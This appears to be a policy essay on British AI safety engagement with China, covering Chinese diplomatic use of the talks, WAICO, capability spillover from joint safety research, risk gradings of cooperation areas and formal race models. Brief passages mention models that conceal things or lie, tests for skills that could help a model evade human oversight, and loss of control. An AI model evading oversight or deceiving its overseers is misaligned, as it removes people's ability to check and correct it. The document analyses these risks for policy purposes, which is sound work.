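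Criticism in late 2026 has mainly concerned security and economic dependence. *China and the UK economy*, published on 2 November 2026 by the cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the government had "no operational China framework". The committee wanted ministers to sort trade with China into red, amber and green zones, with red for capabilities that Britain and its allies must keep. The report has chapters or sections on research collaboration, Chinese purchases of intellectual property, economic coercion, Taiwan and forced labour, but none on whether AI diplomacy gives Beijing standing.

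Alencar (2026), in *Labour’s stance on China prioritises ‘politeness over security’*, reported that the MPs wanted the government to block the sharing of sensitive information with China. The charge of "politeness over security" resembles the old complaint that ministers stay silent to protect the relationship, but the alleged neglect is of British security rather than Chinese repression.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, supports global AI rules alongside a strict China policy. Four weeks after the report, he welcomed Burnham's principles for the G20 and told the prime minister that they echoed many of those in a recent report on AI safety to the House, according to the transcript Byrne published. The government is trying to hold roughly the same position, combining firm limits on what China may buy or learn with a common text on keeping AI under human control.

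Public opinion has had little part in this argument. There seems to be no well-known British poll on working with China on AI safety. A general question about "working with China on AI" would not help much, since respondents might be thinking of anything from an emergency telephone line to Chinese software in hospitals.

### How Chinese officials use British engagement

The critics' clearest evidence is *Keynote Address by Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang* (Zheng, 2025), a speech the ambassador gave on 14 May 2025 to nearly 200 people from British government, finance, trade, science and education. He reminded them that China had sent a delegation to the 2023 summit and that Britain had just attended a Chinese meeting on helping other countries build AI capacity (China Daily, 2025). He also called for more scientific exchange "without overstretching the concept of national security".

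Sunak invited China to Bletchley because AI was dangerous, but a Chinese official used the visit for a purpose he had not intended. Zheng cited it in a speech while asking Britain to worry less about security. Two days later Li (2025), in the state newspaper article *UK should pay no heed to disruptions*, presented British-Chinese collaboration on AI as a large and mostly unused opportunity. The first official AI dialogue took place in Beijing the following week.

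Zheng made a similar case to a wider audience in a 2026 article for the Guardian. According to a summary by the news digest Ainauten, *The future of AI hinges on openness and cooperation*, he argued that competing in isolation was pointless, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and pointed to gains in manufacturing, healthcare and research. He also acknowledged open questions about safety, accountability and human control, the last of which Beijing's account of the 2025 dialogue did not mention.

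Some British readers have objected to the main theme of this picture. In letters to the Guardian, summarised in Ainauten's *China's AI ecosystem is not as open as it claims*, they accepted that Chinese laboratories had released capable models but disputed that Chinese AI was fundamentally open. They cited GeoGPT, a geoscience system that its promoters describe as jointly governed open science but that appears to come with conditions on access. An ambassador who writes in a British newspaper reaches a large audience, but readers can reply publicly, which would not happen in the Chinese state press.

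State media also publish sympathetic British writers. In October 2025 a professor at University College London wrote in China Daily that China could use its "convening power" to keep a dialogue going on AI, and called for trusted and open multilateral mechanisms. The article probably helped Beijing slightly, but a British academic can write such an article without any intergovernmental dialogue.

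Most of these messages were addressed to British people and asked for more British engagement. If Beijing were gaining much wider prestige from engaging with Britain, its officials would presumably mention Britain to other audiences too. Sun Xiaobo, who co-chaired the 2025 dialogue with Britain, had a good opportunity to do so when he presented Shanghai's annual AI conference to the press in July 2026. According to the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he credited Xi Jinping's initiatives and promised help to developing countries. The account does not mention Britain.

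Chinese officials sometimes treat Britain as the country with a reputation to lose. During the cyber dispute of November 2026, Beijing warned that Britain's accusations would damage its credibility on AI safety. That was a pressure tactic, but it would make little sense if only Britain could confer legitimacy.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is supposed to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer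 AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

Those aims are broad enough to include catastrophic risk, but the work planned so far is mainly about development. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation would focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. The organisation does not appear to have a mandate to test models or ask developers to delay releases.

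Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. EconoTimes put the number of founding members at 38 in November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, which made China the first member to do so.

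None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7. Several are allies of Beijing or Moscow, and critics could reasonably see a club of governments that want AI without being lectured about rights. But Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies in the G20, the kind of country Seeley expected both sides to court. Three years after he said so, China can offer such countries a treaty organisation, while Britain has an institute with a very good reputation and a network of testing bodies that most of them have not joined.

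Beijing also presents WAICO as an answer to Western restrictions. Xinhua's commentary *The future of AI depends on sharing innovation, not restricting it* (2026), published the day after the signing, blamed "unilateral restrictions and protectionist policies" for straining AI around the world and leaving developing countries at the margins. It also acknowledged that safety and misuse required closer international coordination. A government could join WAICO without endorsing this view of export controls, but it would be joining an organisation whose host promotes it.

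Britain is not among the reported members, and ministers do not appear to have taken a public position on joining. Singapore is a useful comparison because it works closely with AISI and has good relations with Beijing. Its government was invited and said it would consider the invitation alongside its broader engagement, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI's Response to PQ on Singapore's Position*. The minister was answering a question that paired WAICO with Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Singapore has so far avoided choosing in public, and Britain has done much the same.

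British membership of WAICO would help Beijing much more than any meeting so far has, because the organisation has no rich democracy among its members. Signing a text that Britain largely drafted also gives Beijing some respectability, but British officials can then quote the text back at Chinese ones. The Bletchley Declaration, for instance, named human rights and privacy among the issues that AI governance had to address.

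### Whether Beijing needed Britain

Beijing was building its standing in AI before it attended the Bletchley summit. Shanghai had held its AI conference since 2018, and Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a fortnight before the summit. In July 2026 the Shanghai conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and 432 foreign speakers, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). These are the organisers' figures, and attending does not imply endorsement. But 28 countries were represented at Bletchley, and the Shanghai conference would very probably have drawn the same attendance had that summit never happened.

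António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the WAICO signing. His presence probably mattered more to most of the countries Beijing is trying to win over than anything a British minister could have said.

Britain's approval may still be useful to Beijing because Western approval is scarce. A Chinese official trying to persuade a German or Canadian audience that China takes AI risk seriously can cite the Bletchley summit, whereas citing support from Belarus would not help. That effect is hard to measure, and the published record does not show Chinese officials making this argument very often. Britain's invitation probably gave Beijing a modest gain among Western governments and experts and made little difference elsewhere.

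### Whether Britain has softened its criticism

The claim that talks make ministers go quiet is easier to check, because their statements are on the public record. On human rights, the record around Bletchley contradicts the critics. On 18 October 2023, after inviting China to the summit, Britain delivered a statement at the UN on behalf of about 50 countries condemning abuses in Xinjiang. It joined a similar statement led by Australia a year later. Starmer said that he had raised the treatment of the Uyghurs and the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai with Xi in January 2026, though a private remark is much easier for a prime minister to make than a public statement.

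The critics find more support in British policy on espionage. The arrest that overshadowed the Bletchley invitation led to charges against two men, who denied them, and prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025. The director of public prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, said that the government had not provided the evidence he needed that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. In January 2026, a week before Starmer flew to Beijing, ministers approved a large new Chinese embassy near the Tower of London, over objections from MPs who feared it would help Chinese spies.

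The AI talks explain neither event well. The wording that troubled the prosecution predates the summit. Truss had been preparing to label China a "threat" when she lost office in 2022, and Sunak chose "epoch-defining challenge" instead, as Forrest and Devlin recalled. In January 2026, trade gave Starmer's government a much larger reason to be polite.

Ministers have also acted publicly against China since the dialogue of May 2025. They sanctioned two Chinese companies over hacking, blocked the TTG sale and let the head of the NCSC single out China as a cyber threat.

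One small sign points the other way. The government has dropped the word "challenge" from its formula for dealing with China and replaced it with a promise to protect British security and values, which refers less clearly to confronting China over what it does at home. Burnham needs Chinese agreement for the Manchester Compact, so AI could be part of the reason this time. But only a few words have changed, and a general improvement in relations would explain that just as well.

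None of this rules out quieter forms of restraint. An official might decide not to draft a statement on police surveillance because a meeting in Beijing is due the following month, without leaving any evidence of the decision. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be a better test. If Britain stops joining UN statements on Xinjiang that year, or ministers avoid the subject of AI surveillance while negotiating over AI, the critics will have much stronger evidence.

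### The case for talking anyway

Supporters of engagement reply that shutting China out does not deprive it of a platform, because it has built its own. They argue that if Britain stayed away, more countries would learn about AI governance in Shanghai. This argument is convincing about China's standing, but less convincing about Britain's ability to change anything. China created WAICO after two and a half years of attending summits that Britain started, so inclusion did not persuade Beijing to work only through shared institutions.

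Their other reply is that making a narrow agreement with a government does not mean endorsing anything else it does. Most people would understand that two governments can set up an emergency telephone line without approving of each other's police. This argument is strongest for arrangements kept out of public view. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) spoke of the value of "quiet channels" for listening to adversaries, who she said were often just as worried by the changes in the world. A quiet channel on AI would give Beijing almost no prestige, but it would be hard for MPs to scrutinise, and they might not learn until much later that ministers had conceded something.

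A narrow agreement endorses less than a broad one, but people who watch the signing ceremony on television see handshakes and flags and do not read the clauses. Supporters of engagement tend to defend the text of an agreement even though critics are usually objecting to the images.

Britain could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing its own accounts of the meetings. The fullest accounts on record of the AI dialogue of May 2025 and the strategic dialogue of June 2026 are Chinese, so Beijing chose which subjects the public would associate with them. A British readout that listed the risks discussed, and said whether officials had raised AI surveillance, would make the public less reliant on the Chinese version. Beijing might respond by agreeing to fewer meetings, but London would then have learned something about what Beijing wanted from them.

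Burnham's choice also differs from Sunak's. Sunak could have left China off his guest list, but China belongs to the G20 by right, so nobody can accuse Burnham of legitimising Beijing by inviting it. However, the Manchester Compact needs consensus, so China has a veto over it that it did not have over who tested models after Bletchley. If Chinese negotiators ask for language on the equal right to develop AI, or against "overstretching" national security, Britain will have to decide how much of it to accept in exchange for a duty to report incidents. For 2027, the critics' worry about who writes the rules is more serious than their worry about prestige.

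## What joint safety research would give away

A Chinese signature on the Manchester Compact would transfer no technology, but joint research might. Opponents of cooperation worry that British scientists who help a Chinese laboratory make its models safer will also help it make them better. They have some grounds, because a few of the methods that made AI commercially useful began as safety research. But how much a project would give away varies greatly, depending mostly on its subject.

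RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, clearly and briefly explains capability spillover, in which safety research also makes AI more capable. Its examples are a safety method that directly improves models, discoveries that led to more efficient designs, and a test that developers can reuse for training.

### Training on human feedback

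Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, teaches a model to give the answers that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B). The function σ turns a number into a probability, as it does in CAISI's ability scale. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is about 73%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

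Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly for safety, because people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to write a rule for it. But the reward model learns whatever the raters like, so the same training can make a model more cautious if they reward refusals to help with a bomb, or better at programming if they reward working code. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The company released ChatGPT later that year.

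*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses RLHF as an example of how safety advice could help a rival build more useful systems, including offensive ones. RAND adds that RLHF can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values.

Sharing RLHF would give nothing away now, because Chinese developers have used it for years. A present-day equivalent might be a reliable way to supervise models on work that is too difficult for people to assess. Safety researchers want such a method so they can catch models that are wrong or lying about that work. Developers would want it just as much, because they could use it to train models to do the work better.

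### Interpretability and cheaper models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model so that they can check, for instance, whether it is concealing something. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described parts of language models that they called induction heads. When a word appears for the second time, an induction head makes whatever followed it the first time more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned Jade Leung once, the model becomes more likely to follow the next "Jade" with "Leung".

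The discovery gave designers a simple test for new kinds of model. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere looked for a method that needed less computation but could still do what induction heads do. One result was Hyena, published in 2023, in which the work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. On passages of 2,000 words or word fragments, Hyena matched a standard model while using about 20% less computing power in training. On passages of 64,000, its core operation ran about 100 times faster than attention.

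Guest and Williams write that interpretability work "seems to have contributed" to this advance. RAND is concerned that such systems are no safer than others but suit developers who are short of chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls. An idea from safety research could therefore make those controls less effective.

However, Hyena is weak evidence against joint research. Anthropic and the Hyena team both published their findings, so Chinese engineers could read them without collaborating with Western scientists. Refusing to work with China would not have prevented that. Officials also could not easily have spotted the danger in advance, since a description of how models copy names does not look like a way to save computing power. Hyena has not replaced attention in the leading language models, as far as their developers have disclosed their designs.

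### Dangerous-capability tests as training material

Spillover from tests is easier to predict. Testers need realistic tasks and a way to mark the results automatically to find out whether a model can hack, and developers need both to train a model by trial and error. A developer with a copy of a good hacking test could run its model on the tasks thousands of times, keep the successful attempts and train the next version on them.

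Kimi K3 finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If that rate held, a thousand attempts would produce about a hundred worked examples. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, but even a 1% rate would produce ten. Tests that give partial credit, such as ExploitBench, are more useful for training because the model gets some guidance even when it fails.

A leak would also make the test much less informative for AISI, because a model trained on the questions will score well on them however it performs on other tasks.

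The gain to a Chinese laboratory would still be limited. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws without help from AISI, so it must already have suitable tasks. A British test would save such a company some work, most of all in subjects where good tasks are hard to write, such as biology.

### The four risks of cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sorted safety subjects by dangers like these. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Scott Singer, who proposed the narrow agenda for British talks with China. All listed Western affiliations, so the paper reflects Western views of what a rival might gain.

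The paper distinguishes two forms of cooperation. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them separately. In collaboration, they work together. The ministers' statement at Seoul was coordination, whereas the joint test of OpenAI's o1 model by the British and American institutes was collaboration. Apart from the International AI Safety Report, nearly everything Britain and China have done together on AI is coordination by this definition. The Manchester Compact would mostly be coordination too. Coordination gives away little because each government does the work at home. The leak objection therefore applies mainly to steps Britain and China have not yet taken, such as joint evaluations.

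Bucknall and colleagues took four areas of safety work in which international cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. They drew on game-theory accounts of why states cooperate to list what a government might fear, then reasoned through each area with examples from existing research. Their four risks are:

- The work could push forward the most advanced AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
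- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Scientists who want to estimate how badly an AI attack would damage the power grid, for example, may need detailed knowledge of the grid.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The table shows how they graded each area.

| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival's AI more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
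|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practice | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Protocols did best, giving away the least, because writing them mostly means putting existing knowledge into an agreed form. Two governments can define an AI incident, or agree on what a developer should do when a model crosses a risk threshold, without showing each other a model. The danger with protocols is political, because governments have used international standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecoms standards that Chinese firms pushed through and that Chinese actors then imposed on foreign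 companies in China. They regard this as the exception. Still, the critics' worry about who writes the rules matters most for protocols.

Verification did well because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. If a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, inspectors who check the figure learn whether it is true, but little about how to build a better model. The two sides can also limit the checks to facts they are willing to share, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution.

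Some ways of checking compliance would reveal more. Inspectors in a data centre might notice its security systems, and engineers who design checks into chips may need to know how the chips work. A dishonest partner could build a flaw into the tools and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. Cryptography may also help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends remote monitoring with zero-knowledge methods, which let one party prove that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Nobody has yet made these methods work at the scale of a frontier training run, so joint research on them would take years to produce an agreement that Britain could rely on.

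Evaluations did worse largely because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers later built into some products. A good test can also serve as a measure of progress for someone trying to build a dangerous model. Joint work on the reliability of tests in general, or on false and biased answers, would carry much less risk.

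These grades are expert analysis. Nobody tested how much a rival's models improved after a joint project, and the grades have no probabilities attached. Each area is also too broad for an official to approve or refuse a particular project based on its grade. The "moderate" grade for evaluations, for example, covers both a test for biased answers and one for help with nerve agents. The paper also dates from April 2025, before models could complete long attacks on simulated networks, and techniques for eliciting hacking skill are probably more valuable now.

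Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits, which could be considerable given the doubts that AISI's directors have expressed about current safety methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, says that nations should share some safety research even if they see themselves as competitors. It lists verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable subjects. The list is not independent support for the grades, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues. It is also qualified by the word "certain", which matters most for evaluations.

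### The case for avoiding technical subjects

RAND researchers wanted a simpler rule for American officials. They favoured meeting Chinese experts, since both sides might need the relationships in a crisis, but thought it safer to avoid technical cooperation. Officials could instead compare risk-management frameworks, agree on red lines that would call for greater caution, or exchange lessons about running a safety institute.

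They also expected to learn something. At the time, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were only discussing. Britain is in a similar position. Developers would be asked to report incidents under the Manchester Compact, and British officials could use advice on what goes wrong with such a scheme. People who object that joint research would leak knowledge usually assume that useful knowledge flows only towards China.

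Guest and Williams, who work on AI policy at an American think tank, would let experts discuss more than RAND would. Their brief covers "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of private citizens. Most of the topics they list would also suit RAND, but they include some technical methods that they think add little to a model's abilities, such as ways to detect abnormal behaviour or to stop a system seeking too much influence. They would also let experts share details of tests for skills that could help a model evade human oversight.

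RAND's rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to predict which methods will have side effects, and the history of induction heads shows how hard that is. But it would rule out most scientific work on loss of control, the danger Britain and China most plausibly share. Britain could reasonably take a middle course and allow joint technical work when it would be content to publish everything involved, including drafts. China would then get the results a little sooner than everyone else, and both governments would have more reason to trust the findings because their own scientists had taken part.

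### Subjects on which Washington and Beijing already agree

A subject can be safe to discuss and still lead nowhere if the two governments share no common ground on it. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, policies and company rules. It draws on 430 quotations about AI's risks and governance, read in the original languages, and rates the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Both countries' documents express concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. They also overlap strongly or moderately on consulting a wide range of people and on using AI to improve safety.

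Those subjects are very different from engineered pathogens, but the study may understate the overlap on catastrophic risk, because it uses documents collected in April 2024, five months before China's first AI safety framework described AI systems competing with humans for control. It may also overstate the overlap, because President Trump has since rescinded the executive order on which Joe Biden's AI policy rested. The study contains no British documents, so it is only a rough guide to what London and Beijing could agree on. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a version for policymakers, leaves out topics that either side would consider too sensitive, so its recommendations favour subjects on which talks would be easy.

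Chinese researchers have suggested other subjects. Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* presents the view of researchers at Tsinghua University that the two countries agree on some basic principles about AI in defence but would make more progress on social problems and on the use of AI against crime and terrorism. British ministers would find talks on crime and terrorism very hard to defend, because Beijing has justified its surveillance of Uyghurs as counter-terrorism. Even if officials leaked nothing sensitive, such talks could still do what critics of engagement fear.

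Unofficial talks give some idea of what is practical. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation that counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West. The article recommends that governments start with one or two of the most tractable subjects. That would suit Britain too, since its officials have held only one confirmed AI dialogue with China.

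### What AISI could lose

Most of this work is about the United States, which would be protecting its own discoveries, while Britain would also be protecting other people's. According to its website, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models before their release and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It has no legal power to demand access to a model and relies on the goodwill of developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

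In September 2026 that goodwill turned out to depend on Washington. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The administration withdrew the request 17 days after it became public, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took the change as a sign that the American attitude to international safety work had softened.

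The published explanations of the request do not mention China or any British mistake. If AISI can lose access for more than two weeks because Washington wants to go first, it could lose access for much longer if confidential material reached a Chinese laboratory. Britain would then know less about the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, and AISI would have less to offer the other countries that Burnham wants to help.

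Guest and Williams warn of "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a conversation reveals how advanced a country's AI is. If a British delegate insisted on a strict threshold for one particular kind of cyber attack, Chinese officials who know that AISI sees American models early might guess that an unreleased model can already carry out such an attack. AISI's testers would therefore need to take care even in meetings about policy, and Britain might do better to send diplomats who have not seen the test results.

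AISI also draws on knowledge of weapons. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists study chemical and biological threats, partly in secret. Chinese military scientists probably know a good deal about dangerous pathogens already. They are less likely to know which steps in making a dangerous pathogen British experts consider hardest, or which attacks Britain is least ready for. That information would be more dangerous still if it passed from the Chinese state to a criminal or terrorist.

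UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, so British staff who showed the methods to a Chinese institute could be disclosing American work. Britain reserves that kind of openness for allies. Its October 2026 agreement with Canada covers information on frontier risks and capabilities, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Nearly all the cooperation in that agreement, except work on technical standards, would carry a serious risk of leaks if Britain did it with China.

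### A hotline, a testing protocol and a biological test

The four risks are easier to judge for a particular project than for a whole area of research. Three possible projects are a crisis hotline, a shared protocol for testing models, and a joint evaluation of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A hotline would not advance AI, and it would help Chinese developers only if British callers explained how an attack worked. The main risk is that calls could expose other secrets. If a British official rang to ask about a server in Shenzhen, the call would reveal that British intelligence had traced an attack there, and roughly how long that had taken. A hostile government could also use the line to find out whether its attack had succeeded. Officials could limit both risks by agreeing in advance what a caller may ask and disclose.

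Countries need not be friends to benefit. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust with sustaining a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts through periods of tension. Both governments saw that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure channels between senior AI and cyber security officials, so that neither side mistakes a rapid advance in AI for preparation to attack.

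A shared testing protocol could require developers to test a model before releasing its weights, make a minimum number of attempts at each task, switch off the safeguards during the test, and report both the average and the best result. A Chinese laboratory would not learn much from this, because AISI has published methods of this kind and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses early-warning and red-line thresholds. Officials would have to be careful with details, because a threshold that named a particular pathogen would reveal what British experts were worried about. They would also have to accept that a developer could follow the protocol with easy questions and claim to have passed, which would not harm British security directly but could make a dangerous model look safe.

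A joint biological evaluation would be much harder to justify. The test would probably not advance AI in general, but its questions and marking schemes could help a developer train a model in a subject where good material is scarce. Chinese developers would gain more from the testers' elicitation techniques than British developers, who make no comparable models. The test would also draw on sensitive knowledge of pathogens, and a Chinese participant who copied the material, or a British one who was careless with it, could do irreversible harm. Bucknall and colleagues gave evaluations no grade above "moderate", but a biological one would surely be at the top of that range for the risk of exposing secrets.

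This is a pity, because published tests of Chinese models provide very little information about biology, and joint work could fill the gap. Instead of collaborating, Britain and China could coordinate by separately testing the same open-weight model, each with its own secret questions, and telling each other only whether it had passed an agreed threshold. Neither side could check the quality of the other's test, though a disagreement about the same model would show that one of the tests had a problem. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing environments in which a tester can run a private test on someone else's model. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, so this is better suited to research than to immediate use.

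The same reasoning gives a rough order for the subjects British officials might discuss with Chinese ones. It combines the judgements of RAND, Guest and Williams, and Bucknall and colleagues with AISI's particular position.

| Subject | Risk of giving something away | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an AI incident; reviews of published research | very low | the knowledge is already public |
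| Safety frameworks, red lines, running a safety institute | very low | about procedures, not models |
| Emergency contacts | low | a call may reveal what Britain has detected |
| Verification of facts that both sides are willing to share | low | some methods expose chips or data centres |
| Tests for loss of control | low to moderate | some techniques might also make models more useful |
| Methods for getting the best performance from a model | high | developers can use them directly |
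| Hacking and biological tests | high | they contain dangerous knowledge and training material |
| Results from unreleased models | very high | disclosure would break a promise to a partner |

### How much Chinese laboratories still have to learn

Supporters of technical cooperation can reply that there is little left to leak, citing AISI's estimate of a gap of only four to seven months in hacking. Chinese researchers have also made discoveries that the whole field uses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks in 2015, and nearly every large model now relies on that design. If Chinese engineers are likely to find a method themselves within half a year, a British scientist who mentions it early does not give away very much.

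RAND saw some truth in this but thought that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress sped up. Progress has since sped up, so a six-month lag now means a larger gap in capability than it did in early 2025. AISI's figures also compare Chinese models with American ones that were already on the market. AISI tests some models before release, so its knowledge is further ahead of China's than the published gap implies.

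A gap of a few months also doesn't show why Chinese laboratories trail. They may lack chips, in which case a trick for saving computing power would be more valuable to them than a hacking test. Or they may know less about training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. If so, Chinese developers can already copy much of what public American models do, but have more trouble copying abilities that American developers withhold from the public. AISI's private hacking tests might help them with those abilities.

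The reply works better for safety methods, where Chinese models are further behind, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues of GLM-5.2. British advice on resisting jailbreaks would therefore improve the safety of Chinese models more than their capabilities. But it would do little for downloaded copies, because users can remove the protections.

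None of this makes AISI's confidential material safer to share. The size of the gap in AI doesn't affect what Chinese scientists know about British defences against a biological attack. American officials would also be unlikely to measure the damage before reacting, because they would worry that AISI had failed to keep a secret. Britain could lose its early access to American models for years over one leaked test, even if the leak gained a Chinese laboratory only a few weeks.

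## Formal models of rivals who share safety knowledge

Sharing safety knowledge with China could make the world more dangerous even if it did nothing to advance China's AI capabilities, because people who think a technology has become safer may use it more boldly. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races that show when this could happen. The models are too simple to predict what Beijing or Washington will do, but officials can check some of the facts on which the results depend.

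### The race between speed and safety

Most later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

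A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its precautions. If µ is 2, giving up all of them may not be enough.

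Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They began with the case where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. The cut also adds an accident risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is larger than en.

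A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be just below s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

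The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from these formulas.

| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, learning a rival's capability raises the danger from 33% to 42%. A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both strengths are known, even a very capable leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind. In the bottom row, skill matters less and the teams dislike each other less, so knowing the rival's strength makes the race safer.

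### Luck and disclosure

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead gives each state in a two-state race a probability of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)). A higher m means that a lead in k improves a state's chance of winning by more. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance if m is 1 and 88% if m is 20.

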